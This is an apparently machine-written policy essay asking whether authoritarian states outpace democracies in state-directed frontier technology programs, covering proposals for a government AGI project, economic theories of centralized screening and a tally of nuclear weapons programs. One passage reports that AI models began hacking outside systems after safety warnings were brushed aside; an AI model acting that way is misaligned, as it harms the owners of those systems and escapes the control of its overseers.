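# Do Authoritarian States Outpace Democracies in State-Directed Frontier Technology Programs?

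## What counts as outpacing, and why comparisons of regimes mislead

Governments of every kind have run large programs to reach a new technology before their rivals, including nuclear weapons, space flight, computing, vaccines and now artificial intelligence. Scholars have long argued over whether democracies or dictatorships run such programs faster and better, and which of them accept more danger in doing so. The question took on practical importance in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its *2024 Report to Congress*. Congress had created the Commission in 2000 to monitor how trade with China affects American security. In the report, all twelve commissioners urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can. The original Manhattan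 Project was the American program that built the first atomic bombs during World War II.

The proposal is the first of the Commission's ten key recommendations. Congress would authorize and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The secretary of defense would also give the AI supply chain a "DX rating", which under American procurement law requires suppliers to fill an order before their other work.

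Expecting such a program to win requires assumptions about states as well as about AI. One is that there is a finish line and that whoever crosses it first will keep the lead. The commissioners believe this. In the report's technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), they wrote that a lead in technologies with "first mover advantages" will tip the balance of power. Another assumption is that central direction speeds up progress. But the chapter lists among China's handicaps the "inefficiencies inherent in its state-directed innovation system", which sits awkwardly with its own recommendation. The two views are compatible if central direction suits a single well-defined goal but fails as a way of running a whole economy, or if a democracy can direct a program without the usual waste, though either claim would need evidence.

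*Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a January 2025 memo to the president from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, recommends several government "moonshots" for nearly the opposite reason. It argues that American companies have better models but China's system is "more organized" to pursue AGI, so America should organize itself in a similar way.

Expecting the program to be safe also requires believing that its leaders would hear bad news in time and could act on it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether the United States should centralize AGI development, but warns that a careless or insecure project could damage national security more than leaving things as they are.

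### Regimes, states and programs

Regime type means how a country's rulers gain and keep power, chiefly whether voters can remove them in free elections and whether people can openly criticize them. An autocracy, or authoritarian state, is a country where voters cannot remove the rulers through free and fair elections.

Autocracies differ in how much they constrain their leaders. In a party-based autocracy, the ruling party has its own committees, career ladders and rules, and senior colleagues can contradict the leader or even replace him. Under personalist rule, one leader dominates decisions at the expense of the party, army and civil service. This matters for a technology program because someone has to be able to tell the leader that his favorite project is failing. Countries can also shift from one type toward the other. In 2024 the Commission described Xi Jinping's China as a one-party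 state that had come to demand "absolute loyalty to the individual leader", where hardly anyone could talk Xi out of a step that risked catastrophe. The Commission was writing about war, and its mandate is to look for threats, but a dangerous research program would face the same problem.

For decades most Western scholars thought autocracy was incompatible with innovation. In *How China achieved innovation without freedom*, the Dartmouth political scientist Jennifer Lind (2025) draws on Samuel Huntington to explain why. The censorship, repression and corruption that keep such regimes in power also stifle new ideas, while the free movement of people and information that helps inventors may also help the regime's enemies. Lind thinks China found a way around this dilemma through what she calls smart authoritarianism, which limits repression enough to keep innovation going, with subtler censorship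 and with universities and private firms left partly open. She cautions that showing such states can innovate does not show that they do it better than democracies.

State capacity is a state's ability to raise money, employ competent officials and carry out decisions, and it varies among both democracies and autocracies. Singapore, which Lind cites as the high-tech authoritarian state from which China learned, has a great deal of it, while many dictatorships can barely collect taxes. An autocracy that builds a railway quickly may therefore owe its speed to its engineers and tax offices rather than to its form of government.

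A program is state-directed if a government sets its goal, funding and deadline, regardless of who employs the engineers. Project 596, which produced China's atomic bomb, was state-directed. So was the Manhattan Project, although private companies such as DuPont built and ran many of its facilities.

AGI, finally, is AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work. The Commission's definition combines two standards, describing systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains that would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second standard is much harder to meet, so two countries could each claim to have won the same race by different standards. The Commission nevertheless returned to its 2024 definition in March 2026, in the working paper *Two Loops* (2026). On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial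 intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in U.S. government usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), so the new term may mean only ordinary AI in a federal document.

### How far a government can control AI development

Governments can control AI development loosely or tightly. On the day of the terminology order, six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed a one-page White House accord that Trump called "morally binding". According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the accord calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight but otherwise leaves the companies to regulate themselves.

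Regulation is more binding. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Hastings-Woodhouse uses as a precedent, required developers to notify the government before training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and to share the results of safety tests. The Trump administration withdrew it in January 2025. Rules of this sort constrain a company but don't specify what it must build. A contract does, but the company can usually decline it.

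When a state directs companies by command, they cannot decline. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can compel a company to accept national defense contracts and can control the distribution of the materials, services and facilities that the work requires. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the government might use this authority to claim most of the computing power needed for frontier training. That would in effect forbid such training outside the government's own project, without the government buying any shares. Whether the law would permit this is disputed, especially if neither Congress nor the courts agreed.

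State ownership is the strongest form of state direction. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer, who opposes such control, separates "hard" nationalization, where the state owns the firm, from "soft" forms such as equity stakes and partnerships. *Soft Nationalization* argues that a single consolidated government project is unlikely for legal, political and practical reasons, one being that the industry already has more than a trillion dollars of private funding. It predicts that Washington will instead tighten control one policy at a time as national security worries grow. If that is right, no clear date will mark when AI became a state program, which lends some support to the complaint in The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* that the word "nationalization" can obscure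 as much as it clarifies.

A nationalized AGI effort is AGI development under direct government control, whether the state owns the companies or commands them by contract and law. The program the Commission proposed would certainly be state-directed, but it would count as nationalized only if the leading AI companies lost the power to refuse. The same test applies to China, because autocratic rule does not by itself make every laboratory in a country a state project. The Commission found a mixture of "government-led and ostensibly private efforts" there.

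### Speed, quality and risk

"Outpacing" can mean three things. Speed is the time from decision to result. Quality is how well the result works. Risk tolerance is how much danger a program accepts, which is different from how many accidents it has, since a reckless program may avoid them by luck.

These measures can point in different directions, as OpenAI's news on September 29, 2026 illustrates. The company did well on speed and quality, presenting a wide range of more capable and more independent AI products. Basu recounts that during the presentation, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The episode shows that a lead is little indication of the danger someone accepted to get it, though it isn't evidence about state programs, because OpenAI is a private company in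 a democracy.

Even speed alone is hard to compare. China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964, nineteen years after the United States, but it also decided to build one much later. If we count from each country's decision to its first test, the gap is small enough for historians to dispute. A judgment about how well a regime runs programs has to rest on that duration, even though the date of the test decides who wins a race.

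### Four sources of error

Rich industrial countries can do more of everything, so a lead in technology may reflect a country's resources rather than its type of government. The Special Competitive Studies Project put private AI investment in the United States in 2023 at almost nine times China's, and China's electricity generation in 2022 at about 8,950 terawatt-hours against 4,439 for the United States. If American models lead, the investment gap would be enough to explain it, and if China builds data centers faster, the electricity gap would be enough to explain that.

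Free institutions may well have helped to make America rich, in which case correcting for wealth leaves out part of what democracy achieved. That matters less for a government deciding on an AGI program now, because it must start with the economy it has. It needs to know how much regime type adds at a given level of wealth.

The follower's advantage also distorts comparisons of regimes. A program saves time when someone else has already shown that the goal can be reached, or how to reach it. Much of this advantage is gained legally, since knowing that something works spares a follower many dead ends, and published papers and imported equipment spare it more. Some of it comes from theft. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that witnesses at a June 2026 congressional hearing said decades of stolen technology had strengthened Beijing, while others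 cautioned against broad anti-China measures. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report finding that much of China's "apparent progress" in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. One way to extract capabilities is to train a new model on an existing model's answers.

American legislators have reasons to find copying, and a finding of "much" does not measure how much took place. Still, it is clear enough that copying makes the country that comes second look faster. The United States came first in both nuclear weapons and AI, so copying makes its rivals look faster in those cases. The Soviet Union came first in satellites, so there the United States benefited. Open societies may be easier to copy from because they are open, in which case leakage is partly an effect of regime type. It would then belong in a forecast of who wins a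 race, but not in a judgment of who is better at inventing.

Selection biases the record twice, first in which projects states attempt and then in which ones historians remember. For example, the Commission's account of China's 863 and 973 programs, two large research schemes that began in 1986 and 1997, includes a quantum telephone network, better solar technology and a supercomputer that was for a time the world's fastest, but not the number of projects that failed. If one government started fifty programs and another started six, and each had five successes, a history of those ten successes would make the two look equally capable.

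The programs that states attempt are not a random sample either. Governments tend to take on what their officials think they can manage, and in a market economy they leave much to companies. The Special Competitive Studies Project counted at least two Chinese national programs openly aiming at AGI in early 2025 and no American one, though it judged American models the best in the world at the time. A study of only state-directed programs would have left out those models.

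Finally, secretive states hide failures. The Commission accused the Chinese Communist Party of systematically restricting access to economic data and even to the basic company records that outsiders need for safety controls. Democracies keep secrets too, and the Manhattan Project was among the largest of its time. But regimes differ in how much courts, legislatures, newspapers and opened archives later reveal, and how soon. Secrecy affects the three yardsticks to different degrees. Dates of success are fairly reliable, because a government that has reached its goal usually wants the world to know. Quality is harder to establish, and the Commission itself called some Chinese claims in quantum research "difficult to confirm". Risk is the hardest to assess, because the evidence consists largely of accidents and overruled warnings, which officials have the most reason to hide.

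### Why a few great powers cannot settle the matter

A little algebra shows how badly these errors tangle with regime type. Let T be the number of years a program takes, and suppose that three influences simply add up:

T = a + b·A + c·P + d·F

Here A is 1 for an autocracy and 0 for a democracy, P is 1 for the poorer country, and F is 1 for a follower. The American atomic bomb program scores zero on all three, so its duration gives a. The Soviet and Chinese programs score one on all three, so each gives a + b + c + d. Subtracting the American duration from either of the others gives only the sum b + c + d. Someone who thinks autocracy shortens a program by three years (b = −3) and someone who thinks it lengthens one by three years (b = 3) can therefore both fit the record perfectly by choosing the right c and d. This problem remains even if every duration is known and no failures are missing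 from the record.

Adding more projects from the same countries helps less than it seems to. Ten Soviet programs share one political system, one economy and one set of archives, so for this purpose they are closer to one case than to ten. The useful cases break the pattern. Hitler's Germany was an industrial autocracy that began its uranium research early, with nobody to follow. Britain and France were democracies that built their bombs after the Americans. But there are few such cases, and each has its own peculiarities, such as a lost war or a close ally that had the plans.

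Comparing one country at different times looks more promising, because its size and geography stay the same. The Commission describes a decentralized Chinese research system after the 1980s, with room for local experiment, and then tighter party control under Xi, who began to reform the state laboratories in 2016. But over the same years China also grew much richer and the United States began to restrict its access to advanced chips, so a change in China's results after 2016 could be due to party control, wealth or the chip restrictions.

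## Theories of how centralized and open systems choose and correct projects

There are too few great powers to isolate the effect of regime type from their records alone, so interpreting those records requires a theory of what to look for. Most of the theories that economists and philosophers have proposed treat a technology program as a long series of decisions about which projects to start, continue or drop, and assume that decision-makers are often wrong.

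### The case for concentrated power

An autocrat can commit a large share of a country's money and talent to one goal and keep it there. China's leaders are trying to do this with finance. The Jamestown Foundation's *'Command Innovation' Model Builds Momentum* traces the policy through a December 2021 speech in which Xi Jinping stressed steering capital toward manufacturing and industrial innovation. It also describes state semiconductor funding that covered chip factories and the materials, equipment and design software they depend on.

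State spending on research has a respectable economic justification. Companies left to themselves do too little research because others learn from it, so the company that pays cannot keep all the benefits. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Disruptive Innovation and R&D Ownership Structures of the Firm*, point out that this reasoning, taken far enough, implies that socialism should innovate better than capitalism, which they think the historical record refutes.

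Autocrats also face fewer vetoes. Each approval a program needs takes time and gives an opponent a chance to stop it. And because elections don't bring in a new government that could cancel the work halfway, a fifteen-year program may run to completion.

The economist Raaj Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, discusses two older arguments for centralization. The first is that it improves coordination, which Lenin had in mind when he hoped society would become "a single office and a single factory". The second is that a state that gives a few people great power will take more trouble to find able ones, as imperial China did with examinations that emperors sometimes supervised themselves. Sah has doubts about both. Coordination depends on communication, which distorts information, and it makes each decision wait for others. Examinations come to reward coaching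 as well as ability, and they change more slowly than the abilities a country needs.

The long planning horizon is also less secure than it looks, because it lasts only while the ruler stays in power or successors share the ruler's goals.

### Popper and the benevolent dictator

Karl Popper raised the problem of succession in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), but his main argument is about criticism. Even a well-meaning ruler needs to know whether a measure is having the effect he intended. Authoritarian rule has to discourage criticism, so complaints will not easily reach him. A large undertaking makes this worse because it inconveniences many people for years, and the ruler must ignore their objections to get anything done. In suppressing unreasonable objections, he will also suppress reasonable ones. Meanwhile, the sacrifices accumulate, powerful people stake their careers on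 the plan, and everyone grows attached to the original blueprint.

Popper preferred to change one institution at a time, so that mistakes stay small and people can learn from them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he valued democracy because it offers a regular, nonviolent way to remove bad rulers, and that he rejected the idea that the majority is always right. On his argument, therefore, democracies should have an advantage after a project has gone wrong, but not in picking the right project at the outset.

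It is unclear how far Popper's argument applies to technology. He was criticizing plans to remodel a whole society, where even the planners may be unable to tell whether a step has brought them closer to their goal. Building a rocket is a narrower task, and an explosion on the launch pad shows that the rocket failed even where censors suppress criticism. But a program can reach its goal while poisoning a river or wasting half its budget, and the leader will learn of that only if someone dares to report it.

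Popper conceded that engineers can plan a complicated machine and the factory that will make it, because they have years of trial and error behind them. On this view, large-scale planning works only within the range of that experience, so an autocracy could do well at a big program whose underlying engineering is mature.

### Why bad news does not reach the top

Political economists have since studied what rulers can know. Ronald Wintrobe (2001) describes what he calls the dictator's dilemma, the insecurity every dictator feels about how much support he really has. According to an Independent Institute review of his work, a dictator's power to repress opponents leads most of them to pose as supporters. The more people fear a ruler, the less he can infer from their public support. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025) formalizes the idea and adds that heavy repression also hides the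 ruler's true popularity from the opposition.

The fear that distorts information about loyalty also affects the technical information a program needs, such as whether a reactor design is safe or a deadline is realistic. An engineer who expects punishment for a delay has a reason to report that everything is on schedule, and so does the supervisor who must pass the report upward. Small distortions at each level can add up by the time the report reaches the leader. Rulers also tend to make the problem worse by avoiding competent subordinates, who may become rivals. Egorov and Sonin (2024) find that dictators end up, almost as a rule, in an "informational vacuum", surrounded by loyal but incompetent people. They call this surprising, because a dictator's survival depends on good information.

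Officials also keep failing projects alive out of fear. In *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism*, Sergei Guriev argues that officials who supervise a failing state company prefer to keep it afloat and gamble on a recovery. Selling it would mean recognizing the loss and admitting their own failure, which the state discourages.

Officials in democracies also hide failures, but more outsiders have the motive and freedom to expose those failures. Secret programs lose much of this outside scrutiny, even in a democracy. Party-based autocracies should suffer less from hidden failures than personalist ones.

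### Screeners in series and in parallel

Sah and Stiglitz showed that the arrangement of decision makers matters even when everyone is honest. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) models an organization that faces many projects, some good and some bad, and whose members cannot reliably tell which is which. Each member can report only a yes or no. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every screener approves it. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, so a project rejected by one screener can still be approved by another. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984) compares the screeners to parts of an electrical circuit, wired in series in a hierarchy and in parallel in a polyarchy.

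A polyarchy accepts more good projects than a hierarchy, but also more bad ones. Suppose two screeners judge projects independently, and each passes 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. In a hierarchy, both screeners must approve a project, so 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of good projects and 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of bad ones go ahead. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, so 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96% of good projects and 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51% of bad ones go ahead.

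Which mistake costs more depends on the stakes. If half the projects are good, the expected return per project is

½ × (share of good projects passed) × gain − ½ × (share of bad projects passed) × loss

When a good project earns 3 and a bad one loses 1, the hierarchy returns 0.915 (0.96 − 0.045) and the polyarchy returns 1.185 (1.44 − 0.255). When a good project earns 1 and a bad one loses 3, the hierarchy returns 0.185 (0.32 − 0.135), while the polyarchy loses 0.285 (0.48 − 0.765).

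| Arrangement | Good projects passed | Bad projects passed | Return at (+3, −1) | Return at (+1, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screener | 80% | 30% | 1.050 | −0.050 |
| Hierarchy of two | 64% | 9% | 0.915 | 0.185 |
| Polyarchy of two | 96% | 51% | 1.185 | −0.285 |
| Two rival hierarchies of two | 87% | 17% | 1.220 | 0.177 |

In Sah and Stiglitz's explanation, the two systems treat a project differently only when the screeners disagree. Here they disagree about 32% of good projects and 42% of bad ones. A polyarchy accepts all of these projects, while a hierarchy rejects them. If good and bad projects are equally common, the polyarchy does better only when the gain from a good project is more than about 1.3 times the loss from a bad one. If a good project gains 3 and a bad one loses 1, the hierarchy does better when fewer than about 30% of projects are good.

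The last row of the table combines the two forms. Two separate hierarchies screen projects, and approval by either one is enough, which Sah and Stiglitz compare loosely to a market economy. This arrangement beats the simple polyarchy at the first set of stakes and nearly matches the hierarchy at the second, though it needs four screeners instead of two. They show that with enough layers of this sort, fallible people could in principle choose perfectly, and that only the cost of screening prevents this.

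All these figures assume that the screeners judge independently, which they may not do if they are afraid. Suppose the second official in the hierarchy copies the first because contradicting a superior's favorite is dangerous. The organization then passes 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, the same as a single screener, while still paying two officials. At stakes of +1 for a good project and −3 for a bad one, its return falls from 0.185 to −0.05. At +3 and −1, its return rises from 0.915 to 1.05, because the second check had lost more by blocking good projects than it saved by stopping bad ones. In this model, then, fear of contradicting superiors can improve returns when bad projects do little harm, but it leads to losses when they do great harm. If frightened officials instead refuse anything that might fail, the hierarchy rejects even more good projects.

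### Why a hierarchy is not the same thing as an autocracy

There are good reasons to be cautious about equating Sah and Stiglitz's "hierarchy" with autocracy and their "polyarchy" with democracy. They said they had not examined the "alleged correlation between hierarchies and authoritarianism".

Democratic checks are a series of vetoes. A large American program needs approval from both houses of Congress and normally the president's signature, and a court may still halt part of it. In the model's terms, this is a long hierarchy, which would be expected to reject good projects. An autocrat who decides alone resembles a single screener. The advantage that defenders of autocracy see in having few vetoes is therefore an advantage over democratic government, but not over a democratic country's private economy, where an inventor turned away by one investor can try another.

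Autocracies do not always have a single center, either. In *Soft Budget Constraint Theories*, a survey of research on why central funders cannot stop paying, Maskin and Xu (2001) report that China had given local governments much control over taxing and spending even before the reforms of the late 1970s. Several provinces with their own money can screen projects in parallel under one ruling party.

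A country can change how it screens AI projects without changing its regime. If Washington merged the leading American AI companies into one project, the United States would remain a democracy but would have replaced a polyarchy with a hierarchy. In the example above, that lowers the return from 1.185 to 0.915 at the first set of stakes and raises it from −0.285 to 0.185 at the second. People who think a bad AI project might do irreparable harm will find the second set more realistic. The chance that a bad project goes ahead also grows with the number of independent laboratories. If five laboratories each pass 30% of bad projects, at least one will go ahead with a given bad project 83% of the time. But the single project achieves the higher return at the second set of stakes only if its second screener feels free to disagree with the first.

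One objection is that a hierarchy can never do worse than a polyarchy, because it can always copy one by delegating. Sah and Stiglitz replied that a superior with the right to intervene is also obliged to intervene when something seems wrong, and must keep gathering the information needed to do so. Delegation works like a polyarchy only if the superior can firmly commit to staying out.

### Centralization and the spread of results

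Sah's 1991 paper focuses on how much results vary, whereas most arguments about regimes concern the average. He compares a society to a fortune that several investment managers run independently. Some managers are better than others, but it is hard to tell in advance which. Giving the whole fortune to one manager leaves the average return unchanged but makes the outcome much more volatile, because no one else can offset that manager's mistakes. If the managers' results are independent and equally variable, the standard deviation of the total return shrinks with the square root of their number, so four managers halve it and a hundred cut it to a tenth.

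A highly centralized country may get a leader like Lee Kuan Yew, who many believe did a great deal for Singapore, or one like Idi Amin, who ruined Uganda. Sah argued that people who credit dictatorship for the rise of South Korea and Singapore forget how many developing countries were dictatorships in the same decades and stayed poor. He also thought this pattern might explain why the Soviet economy did remarkably well in some periods but disappointingly overall.

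The two kinds of error have unequal consequences. If a country's performance collapses once its wealth falls below some threshold, one bad ruler can do damage that lasts for many years and that a later good ruler will inherit. Centralized appointments have a similar effect inside organizations, because a good manager who picks many successors improves the whole organization, while a bad one fills it with bad managers.

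Sah assumed equal averages to isolate the effect of spread and did not claim that they hold in practice. Still, his argument matters for anyone judging autocracies by their famous successes, because among many centralized states the best program may outdo every democracy's even if the typical one is no better. The worst may also be worse than anything a democracy would produce.

### Why a single funder cannot stop

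The theories above do little to explain how a project is ended once it has begun. János Kornai, a Hungarian economist who studied socialist economies, observed that socialist governments kept rescuing companies that should have gone bankrupt. He called this a soft budget constraint, meaning a funder's inability to stop paying for a project that is known to be failing. Yingyi Qian and Chenggang Xu applied the idea to research in *Innovation and bureaucracy under soft and hard budget constraints* (1998), and Maskin and Xu set out the steps of their model.

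1. At date 0 the funder decides whether to have experts and committees review proposals before any work starts. A review costs money and delays everything by one period.
2. At date 1 the funder pays for research. During this stage the researchers learn whether their project will be cheap or expensive to finish, but the funder does not.
3. At date 2 the funder pays for development, unless the researchers stop.
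4. At date 3 a cheap project is finished and may earn revenue. An expensive one has nothing to show yet and needs a further payment.
5. At date 4 the expensive project, if the funder has paid again, is finished too, with the same chance of success.

Suppose research costs 1, development costs 2, the further payment is 3, and a finished project earns 4 on average. A cheap project, which doesn't need the further payment, makes a profit of 4 − 3 = 1. An expensive one makes a loss of 6 − 4 = 2, so nobody who knew its type would begin it. By date 3, however, the funder has already spent 3 and cannot get it back. Stopping would lose all 3, while paying 3 more would bring in 4 and cut the loss to 2, so a sensible funder pays. The researchers expect this. They gain from finishing and lose from leaving work unfinished, so at date 2 they keep quiet about what they have learned.

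The funder goes wrong even though no one involved is corrupt or incompetent. It makes the best choice at each moment, but it would have done better to commit in advance to refusing further funding.

A rescue is harder to arrange with several independent investors. In the earlier model by Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin on which Qian and Xu built, a second bank has to provide the additional money. Because it takes a share of the proceeds, the first bank has less reason to supervise the project carefully, and the second bank cannot observe how well the first does so. The rescue may therefore no longer be worth making. In other versions, the investors cannot agree on a plan because they hold different information and have conflicting interests. Researchers who expect no rescue will stop a bad project at date 2, when only 1 has been lost. If 60% of projects are cheap, the single funder loses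 an average of 0.2 on each project it starts, while the group of investors gains 0.2.

A single funder that knows it will be unable to stop projects once they start screens them heavily in advance. In the example, if experts could identify the cheap projects with certainty, the funder would gain 0.6 per proposal, minus the costs of review and delay, and its inability to stop projects would hardly matter. If the experts could not tell the projects apart, the funder would do best to start none. Qian and Xu (1992), in *Innovation and Financial Constraints Centralised and Decentralised Economies*, an early version of the work, wrote that such screening rejects promising projects and delays innovation. They also found that a single funder may run fewer parallel attempts at the same goal, especially when each attempt is small and likely to fail, which lowers the chance that any of them succeeds.

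The handicap is therefore greatest where uncertainty is highest. Maskin and Xu contrast aerospace, where scientists understood the relevant physics from the outset, with the early computer industry, where they did not, and argue that Soviet performance in both fields fits the model. Their conclusion resembles Popper's concession about engineers, though their reasoning is different. The fit is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be, because Qian and Xu already knew that socialist computing had failed when they designed the model, and they used that failure as their illustration.

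Guo and colleagues extend the theory to research whose odds of success nobody can estimate. They cite Kornai's finding that capitalist economies produced 86 of 87 revolutionary innovations made during the Soviet Union's lifetime. This count compares systems of ownership and can't isolate the effect of democracy, because capitalist economies included many dictatorships as well as most of the world's rich countries. Their evidence on drug companies may be more useful. Companies that formed more research alliances with independent firms also invented more new kinds of drug. That is only a correlation, but it suggests that a large private corporation that does everything itself may also have trouble stopping bad projects.

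In this theory, the number of independent funders matters, not whether a country holds elections. A democracy that funds a whole field through one agency has the same difficulty closing failing projects as a planned economy. Maskin and Xu cite the American government's bailout of savings and loan associations as a soft budget in a market economy. They also describe how an autocracy can harden its budgets, since Chinese local governments with limited money of their own could not afford to rescue every failing enterprise. If Beijing now recentralizes technology finance, the theory implies that failing projects will again be harder to close.

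### What the evidence can test

If Qian and Xu are right, centralized states should come closest to their rivals in programs with a well-defined goal and well-understood science, and fall furthest behind where nobody knows which approach will work. They should also try fewer approaches at once and abandon the bad ones later. If Popper and the theorists of dictatorship are right, autocracies should correct mistakes more slowly, particularly mistakes that hurt people without stopping the program, and make more of them under personalist rulers than under party-based ones. On Sah's argument, autocracies should have more than their share of both the best programs and the worst, a pattern that a comparison of average results could miss.

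The most informative cases will be those where a program's organization doesn't match what the theories would expect of its regime. A democracy that runs a program in secret under one funder should begin to show the faults these theories associate with central control, and an autocracy that lets rival teams compete with separate budgets should escape some of them. If the faults appear in autocracies but not democracies, regardless of how they organize the work, Sah, Stiglitz, Qian and Xu have left out something important about political freedom.

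## Nuclear weapons programs compared across seventeen attempts

Nuclear weapons allow a better comparison of regimes than most technologies do, because many governments have pursued the same goal and a test explosion shows when one has reached it. The political scientist Jacques Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, lists 17 countries that launched a dedicated project to build a bomb, from the United States in 1942 to Syria in 2001.

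Hymans adapted the list from a dataset by Sonali Singh and Christopher Way, which separates states that pursued the bomb from those that only explored the option. Each attempt runs from the government's decision to pursue the bomb until its first successful test, its deployment of untested weapons, or its decision to give up. Hymans left out Argentina because he had found that it never had a weapons project, and included Yugoslavia, where President Tito ordered one in 1974. He also added Syria, and he dated North Korea's success to 2009 because its 2006 test had failed. India's "peaceful nuclear explosive" of 1974 counts as a success.

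All seven projects begun before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average, according to Hymans's 2012 book. Of the ten begun later, only three had succeeded by the time the book came out, after about 17 years on average. Six had failed, and Iran's was unresolved. Iran still had no bomb in June 2026, according to 38 North's *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (2026).

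Later programs should have done better than earlier ones. Much of the basic physics had been public for decades by 1970, and most of the later countries already ran a research reactor when they started. In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling predicted that within ten or fifteen years even countries with little industry would not find the bomb difficult to build.

### A tally by regime

The table below groups the countries by how their rulers held power for most of the project. The dates come from Hymans, but the tally is original to this report because he does not sort the projects by regime.

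| Government | Succeeded (years needed) | Gave up (years spent) | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | United States 3, Britain 6, France 6, India 10, Israel 15 | None | None |
| Other | Soviet Union 4, South Africa 5, China 9, Pakistan 18, North Korea 29 | Syria 6, South Korea 8, Iraq 9, Brazil 12, Yugoslavia 13, Libya 33 | Iran |

All five democracies succeeded, in 8 years on average. Of the other twelve countries, five succeeded, in 13 years on average, six failed, and one case remains open. The evidence is suggestive but thin. If regime type made no difference and the ten successes fell at random among the sixteen finished projects, all five democracies would still succeed about 6% of the time.

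Some of the labels are debatable. South Africa held competitive elections but excluded its black majority from them. Pakistan began its project in 1972 under a civilian leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, and by Hymans's dating finished it around 1990 under an elected government, but a general ruled for eleven of the years in between. Counting both countries as democracies gives that group seven successes in seven attempts and leaves the rest with three in ten, though the democracies' average rises to 9 years.

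The democracies' perfect record also depends on what counts as a serious attempt. Hymans treats Sweden, Switzerland and Nazi Germany as having only explored the bomb. Way and Weeks (2012) note in *Making it Personal* that another prominent dataset counts Sweden's effort as a full weapons program. Including Sweden would give the democracies their first failure, and including Germany would give the autocracies a seventh failure.

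The projects' starting dates are a bigger problem for the comparison than the regime labels. All five democracies began before 1970 and succeeded, taking an average of 8 years. The only autocracies that began before 1970, the Soviet Union and China, also succeeded, taking an average of 6.5 years. Every failed project began in 1970 or later, when no undisputed democracy tried to build a bomb. We therefore cannot tell from the tally whether the later projects failed because autocracies ran them or because the bomb had become harder for anyone to get.

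### Treaties, sanctions and poverty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries promised not to acquire the bomb, took effect in 1970. *Botching the Bomb* (Hymans 2012) argues that the treaty alone cannot explain the slowdown. Governments did not seriously enforce its export controls and inspections until the 1990s, at least twenty years after projects started to slow.

That answer is good on inspections but weaker on allies. The Diplomat's *North Korea Goes Nuclear* (2019) recounts that South Korea signed the treaty in 1975 under American pressure, and that the United States repeatedly persuaded Taiwan not to pursue the bomb. South Korea's failure is therefore poor evidence of how well its dictatorship managed scientists.

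Outside pressure was also uneven. Shymanska (2018), in *Regime type and US response to nuclear weapons programs*, observes that India, Pakistan and Israel escaped it, while Iran, Iraq and Libya, all autocracies hostile to the United States, faced serious sanctions. In a tally by regime type, some of the effect of those sanctions will therefore look like an effect of autocracy.

National income explains less than one might expect. China built its bomb in years of famine and poverty, while oil-rich Iraq and Libya spent heavily and failed. But income is an imperfect guide to how many engineers and factories a country has. Gaurav Kampani, reviewing Hymans's book in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), objects that Hymans overlooks Iraq's shortage of technical staff and its weak industry. Another reviewer, Matthew Fuhrmann, suggests that Brazil's project lagged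 partly because the country's need for a bomb declined. Brazil's generals began that project and an elected president closed it in 1990, so counting it as an autocracy's failure is somewhat misleading.

### The first American, Soviet and Chinese bombs

The Manhattan Project took three years, less than any other program on the list, although nobody had yet shown that a bomb would work. It had wartime priority, which let it claim scarce materials and skilled workers ahead of most other users. At its peak it employed about 130,000 people. Fuhrmann thinks its speed is hard to explain without the war.

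The Manhattan Project's managers had enough money to avoid choosing between methods. A bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and in 1942 nobody knew which would be easier to make. The project pursued both, trying several ways of enriching uranium at once, and both routes produced a bomb at almost the same time. In Qian and Xu's model, a single funder may try too few approaches, but the American government, funding the project alone and in secret, tried nearly all of them. It feared that Germany would get the bomb first, so it worried more about delay than about building factories it might not need.

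The scientists could discuss their work more freely than the project's secrecy suggests. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted researchers to know only what their jobs required, but Robert Oppenheimer allowed open discussion at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory he directed. In 1944 the laboratory's physicists found that plutonium made in reactors would not work in the bomb design they had planned for it. Within weeks Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around a harder design, which it tested successfully the following July. If the physicists had been afraid to report the problem, the project might have lost much of that year.

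The Soviet Union took four years by Hymans's count, and this fast program also had high priority. According to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet atomic industry*, Stalin revived nuclear research in September 1942 to find out whether a bomb was feasible, but he made it an urgent industrial effort only after Hiroshima. On August 20, 1945, he put it under a committee led by Lavrenty Beria, who also oversaw the secret police. Counted from 1942, the Soviet program took seven years, one more than Britain's.

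Soviet spies had supplied detailed reports on British and American research well before that. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), summarizing David Holloway's history of the project, *Stalin and the Bomb*, describes Soviet leaders as well informed but in no hurry, even when the Americans were about to test. One KGB officer attributed this to Beria's doubts. The fear and suspicion that keep subordinates from reporting honestly to a dictator also made this regime slow to act on excellent foreign intelligence.

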